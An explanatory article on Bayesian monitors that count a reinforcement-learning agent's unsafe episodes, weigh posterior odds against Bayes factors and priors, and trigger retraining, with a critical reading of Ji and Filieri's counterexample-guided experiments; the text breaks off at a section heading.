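# Bayesian monitoring of a learning agent's rate of unsafe behaviour, and the problem of false retraining triggers

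## What does the monitor watch, and what does it decide?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It has to make mistakes to learn from them, and when it steers a vehicle or a machine, some of those mistakes do damage. Operators who cannot require that the agent never do damage can still limit how often it does so. They then need to judge from a record that grows one entry at a time whether the agent stays within that limit.

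A Bayesian runtime monitor is a small program that runs beside the agent, counts the attempts that ended badly, and calculates how strongly that count supports the conclusion that the agent's rate of unsafe behaviour exceeds the limit. If the support passes a preset threshold, the monitor interrupts the agent and starts retraining. The monitor is least reliable early on, when it has only a few attempts to go on and a short run of bad luck looks much like a dangerous agent. Retraining triggered by bad luck takes time and computation, and it may disturb behaviour that was already within the limit.

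### Episodes and the tolerated bound

In the standard account, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent is whatever learns and chooses, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action; one step later it receives a reward and a new state. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. After each episode the environment resets, and the next one begins independently of how the last one ended. A statistician can therefore treat a series of episodes like repeated tosses of one biased coin, provided the agent behaves the same way throughout. The monitor's calculations start from this assumption, although it may not hold for a learning agent, whose behaviour can change between episodes.

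The monitor records only whether each episode was unsafe, so a minor collision counts the same as a serious one. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) defines an unsafe state as one that breaks at least one safety requirement, for example through a collision, and an unsafe episode as one that contains such a state. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, Ji and Filieri (2023) use a monitor of this kind to trigger retraining, and they end an episode as soon as the agent enters an unsafe state.

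The unsafe rate, p, is the unknown probability that an episode contains an unsafe event, and the tolerated bound, λ, is the highest rate the operators accept. The safety requirement is p ≤ λ. With λ = 0.2, the agent may reach an unsafe state in at most 20% of its episodes. Ji and Filieri chose 0.2 for three of their four test environments and 0.35 for the fourth, a slippery frozen lake on which the agent moves in its intended direction only one time in three. They set the bound according to the uncertainty built into each environment, so λ reflects what an agent can achieve as well as what its operators will accept. Their formal requirement is stricter than anything a counter can check, because it limits the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state over all the ways the agent might behave, whereas a count reflects only how the agent behaves now.

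For a rate monitor, a violation means that p exceeds λ, although research on single episodes often uses the word for one unsafe event. Operators have to infer a violation from the episodes they observe, and one unsafe episode is compatible with a rate of 1% as well as a rate of 90%.

### The rate and the current episode

Much of the research on runtime monitoring instead tries to predict whether the current episode will turn unsafe. SMARLA (2023), for example, monitors agents that assign each available action a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from it. SMARLA groups states with similar Q-values, records which groups the agent has visited so far in the episode, and feeds that list to a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees. At every time step, the forest estimates the probability that the episode will end unsafely. SMARLA raises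 an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around that probability reaches 50%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes on each of three simulated tasks. SMARLA detected all 99 unsafe episodes of a cart balancing a pole, all 132 of a car climbing out of a valley, and 40 of the 59 collisions in highway driving. On average, 71%, 77% and 45% of the time steps remained when the alarm came, which leaves time to brake or hand control to a human. SMARLA also raised 11, 2 and 46 false alarms respectively. Waiting for the lower end of the interval to reach 50% cut the false alarms to 0, 1 and 38, but delayed the alarms in the first two tasks.

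Those counts also show how much the two kinds of monitor can differ. The three agents had unsafe rates of roughly 10%, 13% and 6%, so a rate monitor with λ = 0.2 should not flag any of them, whereas SMARLA correctly raised an alarm in 271 of their episodes.

More recent work models the monitored system itself. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, estimate the probability of a safety breach within a fixed number of further steps, given the noisy sensor readings so far. Their leading example is an aircraft on approach, where camera readings are used to estimate whether ground vehicles will clear the runway. They learn a hidden Markov model, which describes a system moving at random between states that can be observed only indirectly. Each transition probability is an interval, and the monitor reports the highest risk compatible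 with the intervals, which makes its estimates more cautious where data are thin. On a benchmark with two robots, ordinary models with single-number probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed runs, while the interval models almost never did. On the largest airport benchmarks, though, every method's estimates stayed far from the correct risk. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that unsafe runs were too rare in those benchmarks.

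### Why a few episodes settle little

The raw percentage of unsafe episodes is unreliable when the monitor has seen only a few. Suppose an agent's true unsafe rate is 0.1, half the tolerated bound of 0.2. Its first episode has a one in ten chance of being unsafe, which would make the raw percentage 100%. A rule that started retraining whenever the raw percentage passed 20% would retrain this agent if any of its first four episodes were unsafe, since even one in four is 25%. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The raw percentage can also be too low. An agent with an unsafe rate of 0.4, twice the bound, has a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of getting through its first three episodes safely and showing a raw percentage of 0%.

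The usual remedy is an error bar, but the standard formula fails when there are few episodes. For an observed proportion q in n trials, the textbook standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). After three safe episodes out of three, it is zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. After one unsafe episode in five, the 95% interval runs from −15% to 55%, even though a rate cannot be negative.

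Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how unreliable the standard intervals are for tests of language models, which produce the same kind of yes-or-no counts. They drew true success rates at random, simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The standard 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 trials, and less often with fewer. For counts like these, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is an older correction, or the Bayesian calculation that a rate monitor runs, starting from a uniform prior.

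### A running tally

A Bayesian calculation begins with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to every value of p before any data arrive. Each observation updates these plausibilities, and the result is the posterior. The uniform prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. With that prior, after x unsafe episodes out of n, the posterior is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x.

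In practice, the monitor keeps two counters, both starting at one. An unsafe episode adds one to the first, and a safe episode adds one to the second. MIT's course reading *Beta Distributions* (2014) gives a coin-tossing example in which 8 heads and 4 tails update a flat prior to Beta(9, 5). The average of the distribution, (x + 1)/(n + 2), is an estimate of p that a few episodes cannot push to 0% or 100%.

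The monitor has to choose between two hypotheses, that p is at most λ and that p is above λ, and does not need an estimate of p itself. The posterior probability that p is above λ is the share of the Beta distribution that lies above λ. For λ = 0.2 and a uniform prior, some tallies give the following probabilities.

| Unsafe episodes | Raw percentage | Posterior | Posterior average | Probability that p > 0.2 |
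|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet run | – | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 80% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | Beta(2, 1) | 67% | 96% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | Beta(1, 4) | 20% | 41% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | Beta(2, 5) | 29% | 66% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | Beta(4, 8) | 33% | 84% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | Beta(31, 71) | 30% | 99% |

Three unsafe episodes in ten and thirty in a hundred give the same raw percentage, but the probability that the agent is within its bound is 16% in the first case and less than 1% in the second. Four-fifths of the range from 0 to 1 lies above 0.2, so a uniform prior puts the probability of a violation at 80% before the agent has done anything. Much of the 96% in the top row, after a single unsafe episode, comes from that prior. The figure would be right for agents whose unsafe rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but few operators would believe that of their own agents. The Bayes factor, the posterior odds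 of a violation divided by the prior odds, isolates the data's contribution.

### Testing as the episodes arrive

A sequential test is evaluated repeatedly as data come in and may stop at any point, unlike a classical experiment, which has a fixed number of trials and is analysed once. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) presents a sequential test that uses simulation to decide whether an engineered system satisfies a requirement with at least a given probability. After each simulated run, the test accepts the requirement, rejects it, or continues with another run. Its hypotheses concern the probability of success, so they point in the opposite direction from the hypothesis that the unsafe rate is above λ.

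A sequential test needs few runs when the true success probability is far from the required one. In a model of a car's fuel controller with random sensor faults, 8 runs were enough to reject a requirement of 0.9 when the true probability was near 0.36, but rejecting a requirement of 0.99 took 1,626 runs when the true probability was about 0.98. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test that works within a single episode, running at every step of an AI agent's trajectory to judge whether the final output will be wrong.

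A runtime monitor that triggers retraining needs only one of the two exits, so it either triggers or keeps counting. It never concludes that p is below λ, however long it runs without triggering. It can make two kinds of error. A false trigger (a Type I error) starts retraining although p is at or below λ. A missed violation (a Type II error) leaves an agent running although p is above λ.

Because the monitor keeps counting, it usually detects a violation late rather than missing it entirely. The detection delay is the number of episodes between the start of the violation and the trigger. If p = 0.4 and the bound is 0.2, every ten episodes of delay include four unsafe ones on average, compared with two at the bound. Requiring stronger evidence before a trigger makes false triggers rarer but lengthens the delay.

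### The loop

Put together, the monitor and the agent go round a short cycle:

1. The agent acts, completing one episode in its real environment and usually learning as it goes.
2. The monitor counts the episode as safe or unsafe and adds one to the matching counter.
3. The monitor tests whether the evidence for p > λ has passed the threshold. If it has not, the cycle returns to step 1.
4. If it has, the monitor triggers. Normal operation stops and the agent retrains, in Ji and Filieri's system on small offline simulations of the situations that led it into trouble.
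5. The monitor resets both counters to one, and the agent goes back to step 1.

The monitor resets its count because retraining is meant to change the agent's behaviour. If it does, keeping the old episodes would count the old agent's failures against the new one. But the reset also discards whatever protection a long record gave against bad luck. After every trigger, justified or not, the monitor returns to the top row of the table, where one unsafe episode raises the probability of a violation from 80% to 96%.

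## How does a Bayes factor turn a count of unsafe episodes into a decision?

The Bayes factor measures how much the observed episodes change the odds of a violation from their prior value. Once the posterior is known, computing the factor takes one division, of the posterior odds by the prior odds.

### From a count to a Bayes factor

A Beta prior with parameters a and b gives each unsafe rate p a plausibility proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and is uniform when a = b = 1. If episodes are independent and the agent's rate stays constant, a particular sequence of n episodes, k of them unsafe, has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, so the posterior is proportional to pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is a Beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k.

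Let F(λ) be the posterior's distribution function at the bound, which is the share of the posterior at or below λ and therefore the probability that there is no violation. Let F₀(λ) be the same share of the prior. Then:

- posterior odds of violation = (1 − F(λ)) / F(λ)
- prior odds of violation = (1 − F₀(λ)) / F₀(λ)
- Bayes factor = posterior odds / prior odds

Statistical software computes F directly, but with a uniform prior it can also be calculated by hand, because F(λ) equals the chance that an agent with an unsafe rate of exactly λ would have at least k + 1 unsafe episodes in n + 1. For one unsafe episode out of one, k and n are both 1, so F(0.2) is the chance of two unsafe episodes out of two, which is 0.2² = 0.04. The posterior odds that the rate is above 0.2 are 0.96/0.04, or 24 to 1. The prior odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, so the Bayes factor is 24/4 = 6.

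| Unsafe episodes | Posterior odds of violation | Bayes factor for violation |
|---|---|---|
| none yet run | 4 | 1 |
| 1 of 1 | 24 | 6 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 1 of 5 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 3 of 10 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 30 of 100 | 140 | 35 |

After five episodes, one of them unsafe, the posterior odds still favour a violation by 1.9 to 1. But they have fallen from 4 to 1, so the Bayes factor is below 1 and the five episodes are evidence against a violation. *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength* (Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans, 2023) states the general rule that a Bayes factor exceeds 1 exactly when the data have raised the probability of the hypothesis. A monitor that triggered whenever the posterior odds exceeded 1 would retrain this agent even though its record had made a violation less likely. It would also trigger before the first episode, when the odds are 4 to 1.

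The Bayes factor also equals the prior-weighted average probability of the record over all rates above λ, divided by the same average over all rates at or below λ. Under the uniform prior with λ = 0.2, the rates above λ average 0.6 and the rates below it average 0.1, so an unsafe first episode is six times as probable with a violation as without one. For a safe first episode, the averages are 0.4 and 0.9, so the Bayes factor is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

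Operators who disagree with the uniform prior's 4 to 1 odds of violation can multiply the Bayes factor by their own prior odds. For example, a one in ten chance of violation gives prior odds of 1 to 9. One unsafe episode has a Bayes factor of 6, which raises those odds to 2 to 3. The probability of violation is then 40%, compared with 96% under the uniform prior. Using different odds changes the prior probability of each hypothesis but keeps the uniform prior's distribution of rates within each one.

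### Jeffreys's test and his scale

The method grew out of work by the British scientist Harold Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch on how evidence supports scientific laws. They derived the odds form of Bayes' theorem in 1921, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015). Jeffreys turned it into a test in a 1935 paper and in the book *Theory of Probability*. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes the Bayes factor as the posterior odds of a hypothesis when its prior probability is one-half. This is because the Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, which are 1 in that case. A uniform prior gives the hypothesis a probability of one-half only if λ is 0.5.

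In Jeffreys's test, the analyst collects a fixed sample, computes the Bayes factor once, and reads the strength of the evidence from a scale. On that scale, a value between 1 and about 3.2 is barely worth mentioning. Evidence is substantial up to 10, strong up to about 32, very strong up to 100 and decisive beyond that. In the running example, an unsafe first episode is substantial evidence of a violation. A second in a row brings the Bayes factor to 31, and a third brings it to 156, which is decisive. Yet an agent exactly at the bound starts with three unsafe episodes one time in 125. Thirty unsafe episodes in a hundred give a Bayes factor of only 35.

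Some statisticians reject a universal scale for Bayes factors. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) gives an example in which an observation makes a claim a thousand times more probable, far into Jeffreys's decisive range, yet the claim remains improbable because its prior probability was so low. Al-Labadi and colleagues conclude that the ratio shows whether the evidence is for or against a claim, but that the strength of the evidence has to be judged from a posterior probability. The same problem can arise in monitoring. If operators have good reason to put the chance of a violation at one in a thousand, a Bayes factor of 100 raises it to only about 9%.

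### A sequential version for simulated systems

Jeffreys's test became sequential in statistical model checking. Engineers in this field run a simulator many times to judge whether a system has some property with at least a required probability. In *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems* (2009), Jha, Clarke and colleagues recomputed the Bayes factor after every simulated run and stopped as soon as it was large or small enough. The established alternative was Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two single values of the unknown probability. To test a bound with it, engineers have to choose a zone around the bound where they will accept either answer. The Bayes factor averages over all values on each side of the bound and needs no such zone.

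Jha and colleagues compared the Bayesian test with Wald's test on models of a growth-factor signal, a circadian clock and the cell cycle, after adjusting Wald's test so that both distinguished the hypotheses about equally well. The Bayesian test needed fewer runs on the first two models and usually fewer on the third. Both tests slowed down as the required probability approached the true one, but the Bayesian test slowed less sharply.

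Zuliani and colleagues published a fuller version of the procedure in 2013. Their success probability corresponds to 1 − p here, and their required minimum to 1 − λ. Their Bayes factor measures the evidence that the requirement is met, so it is the reciprocal of the one in the table above. In terms of unsafe rates, the algorithm concludes that the system violates its bound once the Bayes factor for violation exceeds a threshold T, and that the system is within its bound once that factor falls below 1/T.

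Zuliani and colleagues tested a simulated fuel controller that compensates for one failed sensor but shuts the engine down if two or more fail together. They counted a run as unsafe if the fuel flow stayed at zero for a full second within the first 100 seconds. They tried four combinations of fault rates, with uniform priors and a threshold of T = 1,000, for which they give an error bound of 1/T. The table, restated in terms of unsafe rates, shows how many runs the test needed to decide in either direction.

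| Estimated unsafe rate | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 58 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 32 | 95 | 394 | 710 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 9 | 16 | 24 | 44 | 1,626 |
| under 0.01 | 9 | 16 | 24 | 44 | 239 |

Two failures in a row are enough to show that a system with a failure rate of 64% exceeds a bound of 1%. It took 710 runs to show that a system with a failure rate of 15% exceeds a bound of 10%. A monitor would have to observe those 710 runs as real episodes, about a hundred of them unsafe. The Bayes factor calculations are fast, taking about one second of the longest test, which ran for 3,995 seconds on a desktop computer.

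### The missing prior odds

The 2009 and 2013 papers give different formulas for the Bayes factor. In the 2009 paper, Jha and colleagues correctly define it as the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. But their formula for computing it, 1/F − 1, gives the posterior odds that the requirement holds, where F is the posterior distribution function of the success probability, evaluated at the required minimum. In the 2013 paper, Zuliani and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the earlier one, multiply these odds by the prior odds against the requirement, which gives the Bayes factor.

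The run counts show which formula the software used, because we can calculate when the test will stop if every run succeeds. With T = 1,000 and the full formula, the test stops after 44 successes for λ = 0.1 and after 239 for λ = 0.01, matching the table. With the shorter formula, it would have stopped after 65 and 687. The 2009 paper also lists ten run counts for two biochemical models, and all ten fit the full formula with a threshold of 100. The omission therefore seems to affect only the printed formula, not the experiments. However, a programmer who copied the printed formula into a monitor would get posterior odds labelled as a Bayes factor.

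A uniform prior favours a violation whenever λ is below 0.5. In that case, a monitor that uses the posterior odds, without dividing by the prior odds to get the Bayes factor, is quicker to trigger and slower to accept that an agent is within its bound. The posterior odds exceed T whenever the Bayes factor exceeds T divided by the prior odds. With λ = 0.2 the prior odds are 4 to 1, so a threshold of 100 on the posterior odds is equivalent to a threshold of 25 on the Bayes factor. With λ = 0.001 the prior odds are 999 to 1, and the same threshold is equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 0.1, so the monitor would trigger even on data that are clear evidence against a violation.

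### A very small bound

Suppose the operators tolerate one unsafe episode in a thousand, and the agent has one in its first 50. With a uniform prior on the agent's rate of unsafe episodes, the posterior is Beta(2, 50). The posterior probability that the rate is below 0.001 is about 0.00123, so the posterior odds of a violation (a rate above 0.001) are about 809 to 1. The prior odds were 999 to 1. The Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, 809/999, or about 0.81, which is slight evidence against a violation. The probability of a violation falls from 99.90% to 99.88%.

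Neither number matches common sense. One unsafe episode in 50 is twenty times the tolerated frequency, and an agent exactly at the bound has less than a 5% chance of any unsafe episode in its first 50. A single unsafe episode should therefore raise some suspicion, but it isn't enough to conclude that the agent exceeds the bound.

The posterior odds are so high because 99.9% of the uniform prior's weight lies above the bound. An agent that never did anything unsafe would need 692 episodes to bring the odds below 1 to 1, compared with three if the bound were λ = 0.2.

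The Bayes factor is low for a related reason. Under the uniform prior, a violation could be any rate between 0.1% and 100%. About half of that range lies above 50%, where a record of one unsafe episode in 50 practically never occurs. A rate of 2% would produce that record with a probability of 37%, but the prior gives little weight to rates in that region. The probability of the record therefore averages only 2.0% over the rates above the bound, compared with 2.4% over the rates below it. The agent looks compliant only because most of the violation rates in the comparison are far too high to fit the record.

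A prior that gives substantial weight to low rates reverses the result. Beta(1, 693) has a mean of about 0.0014 and puts almost exactly half of its weight on each side of 0.001. With that prior, one unsafe episode in 50 gives a Bayes factor of 4.9 in favour of a violation. Because the prior odds are nearly even, the posterior odds are also 4.9 to 1.

One of the run counts from 2009 shows the same problem in a test that accepted compliance. Jha and colleagues tested whether a model of a protein cycle in yeast had a certain property with a probability of at least 0.9999, which corresponds to a λ of 0.0001. The test accepted this after 99 runs. With a uniform prior, 99 successes do give a Bayes factor of 100 for compliance. But that prior had given compliance a probability of 0.01%, and the 99 successes raised it to only about 1%, so the test accepted a hypothesis that was about 99% likely to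 be false under its own posterior.

### How the prior shapes the evidence

A prior specifies both how much probability lies on each side of the bound and how that probability is distributed within each side. The Bayes factor divides out the first but still depends on the second. Kass and Raftery therefore consider it important to check how much the conclusions depend on the prior.

*Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling* (Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2014) describes an intuitive way to set a Beta prior. The paper tests whether a program meets a requirement with a given probability by randomly sampling paths through the program, each of which stands for all the inputs that would follow it. To set the prior, an engineer guesses the probability and states how many observed samples the guess is worth. The first parameter of the Beta distribution is the guess multiplied by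 that number of samples, and the second is the number of samples left over. The uniform prior is therefore a guess of 50% worth two samples. An operator who expects an unsafe rate of 0.1 and trusts that guess as much as 20 observed episodes would use Beta(2, 18).

For engineers with no such guess, Filieri and colleagues suggest Beta(½, ½), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Their formula for the Bayes factor includes the prior-odds term, but they say the term equals 1 when the prior is non-informative. That is true only if the prior puts equal probability on each side of the bound. With a bound of λ = 0.2, Beta(½, ½) gives a violation a 70% probability, or odds of 2.4 to 1, so setting the term to 1 would again produce the posterior odds instead of the Bayes factor.

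The next table compares the three priors for a bound of 0.2. Each cell gives the posterior odds of violation, followed by the Bayes factor.

| Prior | Prior odds | 1 unsafe of 1 | 3 unsafe of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 4 | 24; 6 | 5.2; 1.3 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 2.4 | 24; 9.9 | 3.9; 1.6 |
| Beta(2, 18) | 0.09 | 0.26; 2.9 | 0.40; 4.4 |

With Beta(2, 18), a violation remains less likely than not after three unsafe episodes in ten, because the operator initially thought it improbable. Yet the Bayes factor is more than three times as large as with the uniform prior. Among rates that count as violations, Beta(2, 18) puts most of its probability a little above 0.2, which fits three in ten well, whereas the uniform prior spreads its probability evenly up to 1. One unsafe first episode is much stronger evidence of a violation than three in ten under the uniform prior, but weaker evidence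 under Beta(2, 18).

In experiments on simulated systems, priors mattered most in close cases. Jha and colleagues tried three priors on the cell-cycle model, whose true success probability was 0.34. With a prior that peaked near the truth, the test needed fewer runs and distinguished the hypotheses better. A prior that peaked around 0.5 made the test worse at distinguishing them, although the test still did well when the required probability was far from the true one.

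Zuliani and colleagues repeated the fuel-controller tests with priors concentrated around the system's actual failure rate. The test that had taken 710 runs now took 255, and the longest test fell from 1,626 runs to 1,463. These reductions make the method look more efficient than it is, because the priors came from earlier estimates on the same system. The prior for the 255-run test was centred on an estimate that had itself taken 8,331 runs.

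Zuliani and colleagues consider a uniform prior good enough in practice, because simulated runs are easy to generate and enough data will outweigh any reasonable prior. The exception is a prior that gives some range of rates zero probability, which no amount of data can raise. Neither reason fully applies to a runtime monitor, because its data are real episodes, some of them harmful, and it discards them after every retraining. The monitor therefore makes many of its decisions while the prior still has a large influence.

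### Which number has to pass the threshold?

Posterior odds and the Bayes factor are easy to confuse in a written trigger rule. In their 2014 paper, Filieri and colleagues stop sampling when the odds in favour of one hypothesis exceed a threshold, and in a parenthesis they equate those odds with the Bayes factor. Ji and Filieri, who list that paper among their references, interrupt the agent when the odds that its unsafe rate exceeds λ are larger than a prescribed "Bayes factor" β. Taken literally, their rule compares posterior odds with β, but the threshold's name suggests that the Bayes factor must exceed it.

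Ji and Filieri set β to 1 in all four of their environments, and at that value the two readings give noticeably different monitors. With a bound of 0.2, a uniform prior and 50 episodes, the posterior odds exceed 1 once 10 episodes are unsafe (20%, the tolerated rate), but the Bayes factor exceeds 1 only once 13 are (26%). With 10, 11 or 12 unsafe episodes, a monitor using the posterior odds would retrain the agent, and one using the Bayes factor would let it continue. A prior that put equal weight on each side of 0.2 would remove the disagreement, because the posterior odds and the Bayes factor would then be equal.

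## How was the monitor used to trigger retraining, and what did the experiments show?

Ji and Filieri built their system for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and discovers that a state is unsafe only by entering it. They wanted as much of this trial and error as possible to happen in the offline simulations that follow a trigger. Most of the experiments measure the whole system, so they give only indirect evidence about the monitor.

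### From a trigger to a retrained agent

The agents learn by Q-learning. After each move, the agent shifts the Q-value of the action it just took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The learning rate sets what fraction of the way it shifts. In the two environments with a finite number of states, Ji and Filieri store the Q-values in a table. In the two continuous ones, they use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes picks one at random, so it never stops exploring.

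Once the monitor triggers, the system builds a simplified, abstract model of everything the agent has seen so far. It encloses every unsafe state the agent has visited in as few boxes as possible. The boxes may also contain at most 5% of the safe states in three of the environments, and at most 15% in the fourth. The boxes and the regions around them become the model's states, and the system uses the recorded episodes to estimate the probabilities of moving from one to another. The system then merges neighbouring regions that have the same label and nearly the same transition probabilities. In one grid world, this reduced 3,200 states to 30.

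The system searches the abstract model for counterexamples to the safety requirement. A counterexample is a set of states, with one action for each, such that an agent following those actions would reach an unsafe state with a probability above λ. An optimisation solver looks for the smallest such set and favours actions with high Q-values, because the agent is most likely to take them. To obtain different counterexamples, the system rules out some of the solver's earlier choices and runs the solver again.

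Each counterexample then serves as a simulator. A simulated episode starts where real episodes start and follows the counterexample's actions. The simulator samples the next abstract state from the model's probabilities, then picks a matching real move from the record for the agent to train on. When the episode reaches an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty, which lowers the Q-value of its last action and, through further updates, the Q-values of the actions that led there. The system discards episodes for which the record contains no matching move, which sometimes happens because a box covers safe states as well as unsafe ones.

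The higher the learning rate, the more a single penalty lowers an action's Q-value. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 0.5 and leads straight to an unsafe state with a penalty of −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new Q-value is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. With a learning rate of 0.9, it is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.85. Ji and Filieri used the lower rate on the frozen lake and the higher one in a grid world. Retraining does not forbid the action in either case, so the agent may still take it at random, or choose it again if the alternatives turn out to be worse.

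### Why the count resets and the record does not

Without the reset, an agent's old failures would still raise the monitor's estimate of its unsafe rate long after retraining had improved its behaviour. Suppose that λ = 0.2, the prior is uniform, and 20 of an agent's first 50 episodes are unsafe. Retraining then cuts its unsafe rate to 0.1. If the monitor kept the old episodes, the posterior odds would still favour a violation for about another 100 episodes, and the monitor would keep triggering retraining even though the agent's unsafe rate was half the tolerated bound.

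The system keeps the recorded episodes and adds them to the map. An unsafe state stays unsafe however the agent changes, so old episodes are still good evidence about the environment even when they no longer reflect how the agent behaves.

When retraining fails, the reset delays the next attempt because the monitor must start collecting evidence again and needs at least 50 episodes before it can trigger. If the agent's unsafe rate were still 0.4, about 20 more unsafe episodes would occur on average before the next retraining.

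### The rule that the experiments used

Besides the threshold of 1, Ji and Filieri required at least 50 samples before a trigger "to reduce false positive triggers". The monitor updates once per episode, so each sample is one episode. They do not explain why they chose 50.

The paper's appendix supports the literal reading of the trigger rule, in which the posterior odds have to pass the threshold. It calls the compared quantity a Bayes factor but writes it as P(H₀|S)/P(H₁|S), which is the posterior odds. Because the threshold is 1, the monitor triggers as soon as a violation is more likely than not. The appendix also says that retraining starts when the likelihood of a violation "significantly surpasses" that of compliance, but the threshold requires no such margin.

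The paper does not specify the prior. Its appendix takes the estimator from the 2014 paper by Filieri and colleagues, where the default prior is Beta(½, ½). If the trigger is computed from the posterior odds, this prior and a uniform prior give the same result after 50 episodes. The monitor triggers if at least 10 of them were unsafe when λ = 0.2, or at least 18 when λ = 0.35. An exact reproduction would still need the calculation from the prototype code that Ji and Filieri released with the paper.

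### Four environments

In every environment, the agent chooses to move up, down, left or right and must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. In DiscreteGrid, it must visit two kinds of goal in a fixed order, and each move has a 15% chance of going in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout, but positions are continuous and the length of each move varies. FrozenLake is the slippery lake with λ = 0.35. MarsRover takes place in Melas Chasma, a canyon on Mars. Its movement is noisy, and no set of boxes can exactly match the outlines of its unsafe regions.

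Ji and Filieri compared their method with ordinary Q-learning in the finite environments and ordinary DQN in the continuous ones. In the finite environments they also tested LCRL, an earlier method that adjusts the agent's rewards to encourage it to satisfy a formal specification, here avoiding unsafe states. They did not test LCRL in the continuous environments because its continuous version trains entirely offline on randomly sampled data, so there was no exploration to compare for safety.

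The table gives the share of safe episodes during exploration, with the reward in brackets. The target share is 1 − λ, and the last column shows the relative increase in the safe share over ordinary learning. The plotted learning curves average 10 runs.

| Environment | Target | Ordinary learning | LCRL | Counterexample-guided | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 80% | 29.9% (0.924) | 38.7% (0.99) | 57.2% (0.99) | 91% |
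| FrozenLake | 65% | 33.9% (0.55) | 40.1% (0.54) | 44.3% (0.59) | 31% |
| HybridGrid | 80% | 54.8% (0.753) | – | 68.7% (0.78) | 25% |
| MarsRover | 80% | 68.1% (0.947) | – | 77.5% (0.86) | 14% |

The counterexample-guided agents were safer than the others in all four environments and earned at least as much reward in three. In MarsRover, they earned about 9% less reward than ordinary DQN. Ji and Filieri attribute this to more cautious exploration, which may be slower to find the best route.

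### What the 40.3% measures

The method increased safe episodes by an average of 40.3% compared with ordinary learning, as the paper's introduction says. The abstract wrongly reports this figure as a reduction in safety violations. The figure is the average of the four relative increases in the table, and DiscreteGrid contributes more than half of their total. Without it, the average would be about 23%.

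An increase in safe episodes can look impressive when there were few to begin with. An agent that went from 1% safe episodes to 2% would show a 100% improvement while almost all its episodes remained unsafe. For operators who tolerate a certain unsafe rate, the fall in that rate is more useful:

| Environment | λ | Unsafe rate, ordinary learning | Unsafe rate, counterexample-guided | Relative fall |
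|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.2 | 70.1% | 42.8% | 39% |
| FrozenLake | 0.35 | 66.1% | 55.7% | 16% |
| HybridGrid | 0.2 | 45.2% | 31.3% | 31% |
| MarsRover | 0.2 | 31.9% | 22.5% | 29% |

The average fall in unsafe episodes is 29%, which is still substantial. The improvement over LCRL is also smaller when measured this way. The abstract's 29.1% is the average of a 48% rise in safe episodes in DiscreteGrid and a 10% rise in FrozenLake, while unsafe episodes fell by 30% and 7% respectively.

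Every unsafe rate in the table exceeds its tolerated bound. The rate in MarsRover was close to its bound, but the rate in DiscreteGrid was more than twice its bound. These figures seem to cover all of training, including the early episodes when the agent had learned nothing, so the trained agents may have been within their bounds by the end. In DiscreteGrid, the plotted safety rate rose above the target, and the agent needed no retraining after the first 1,000 episodes. FrozenLake took longer to reach a stable safety rate and retrained more often, which Ji and Filieri attribute to the randomness of movement on the ice. In the two continuous environments, retraining became less frequent over time.

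High unsafe rates early in training also limit what the experiments can show about false triggers. While the agents were far above the bound, almost any trigger would have been correct, even from a monitor that ignored the data. On the frozen lake, the first abstract model that the paper shows is from after the first 50 episodes, which suggests that the monitor triggered as soon as the minimum allowed. The experiments could test for false triggers only later in training, once an agent had come within its bound.

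### Changing the threshold and the checking interval

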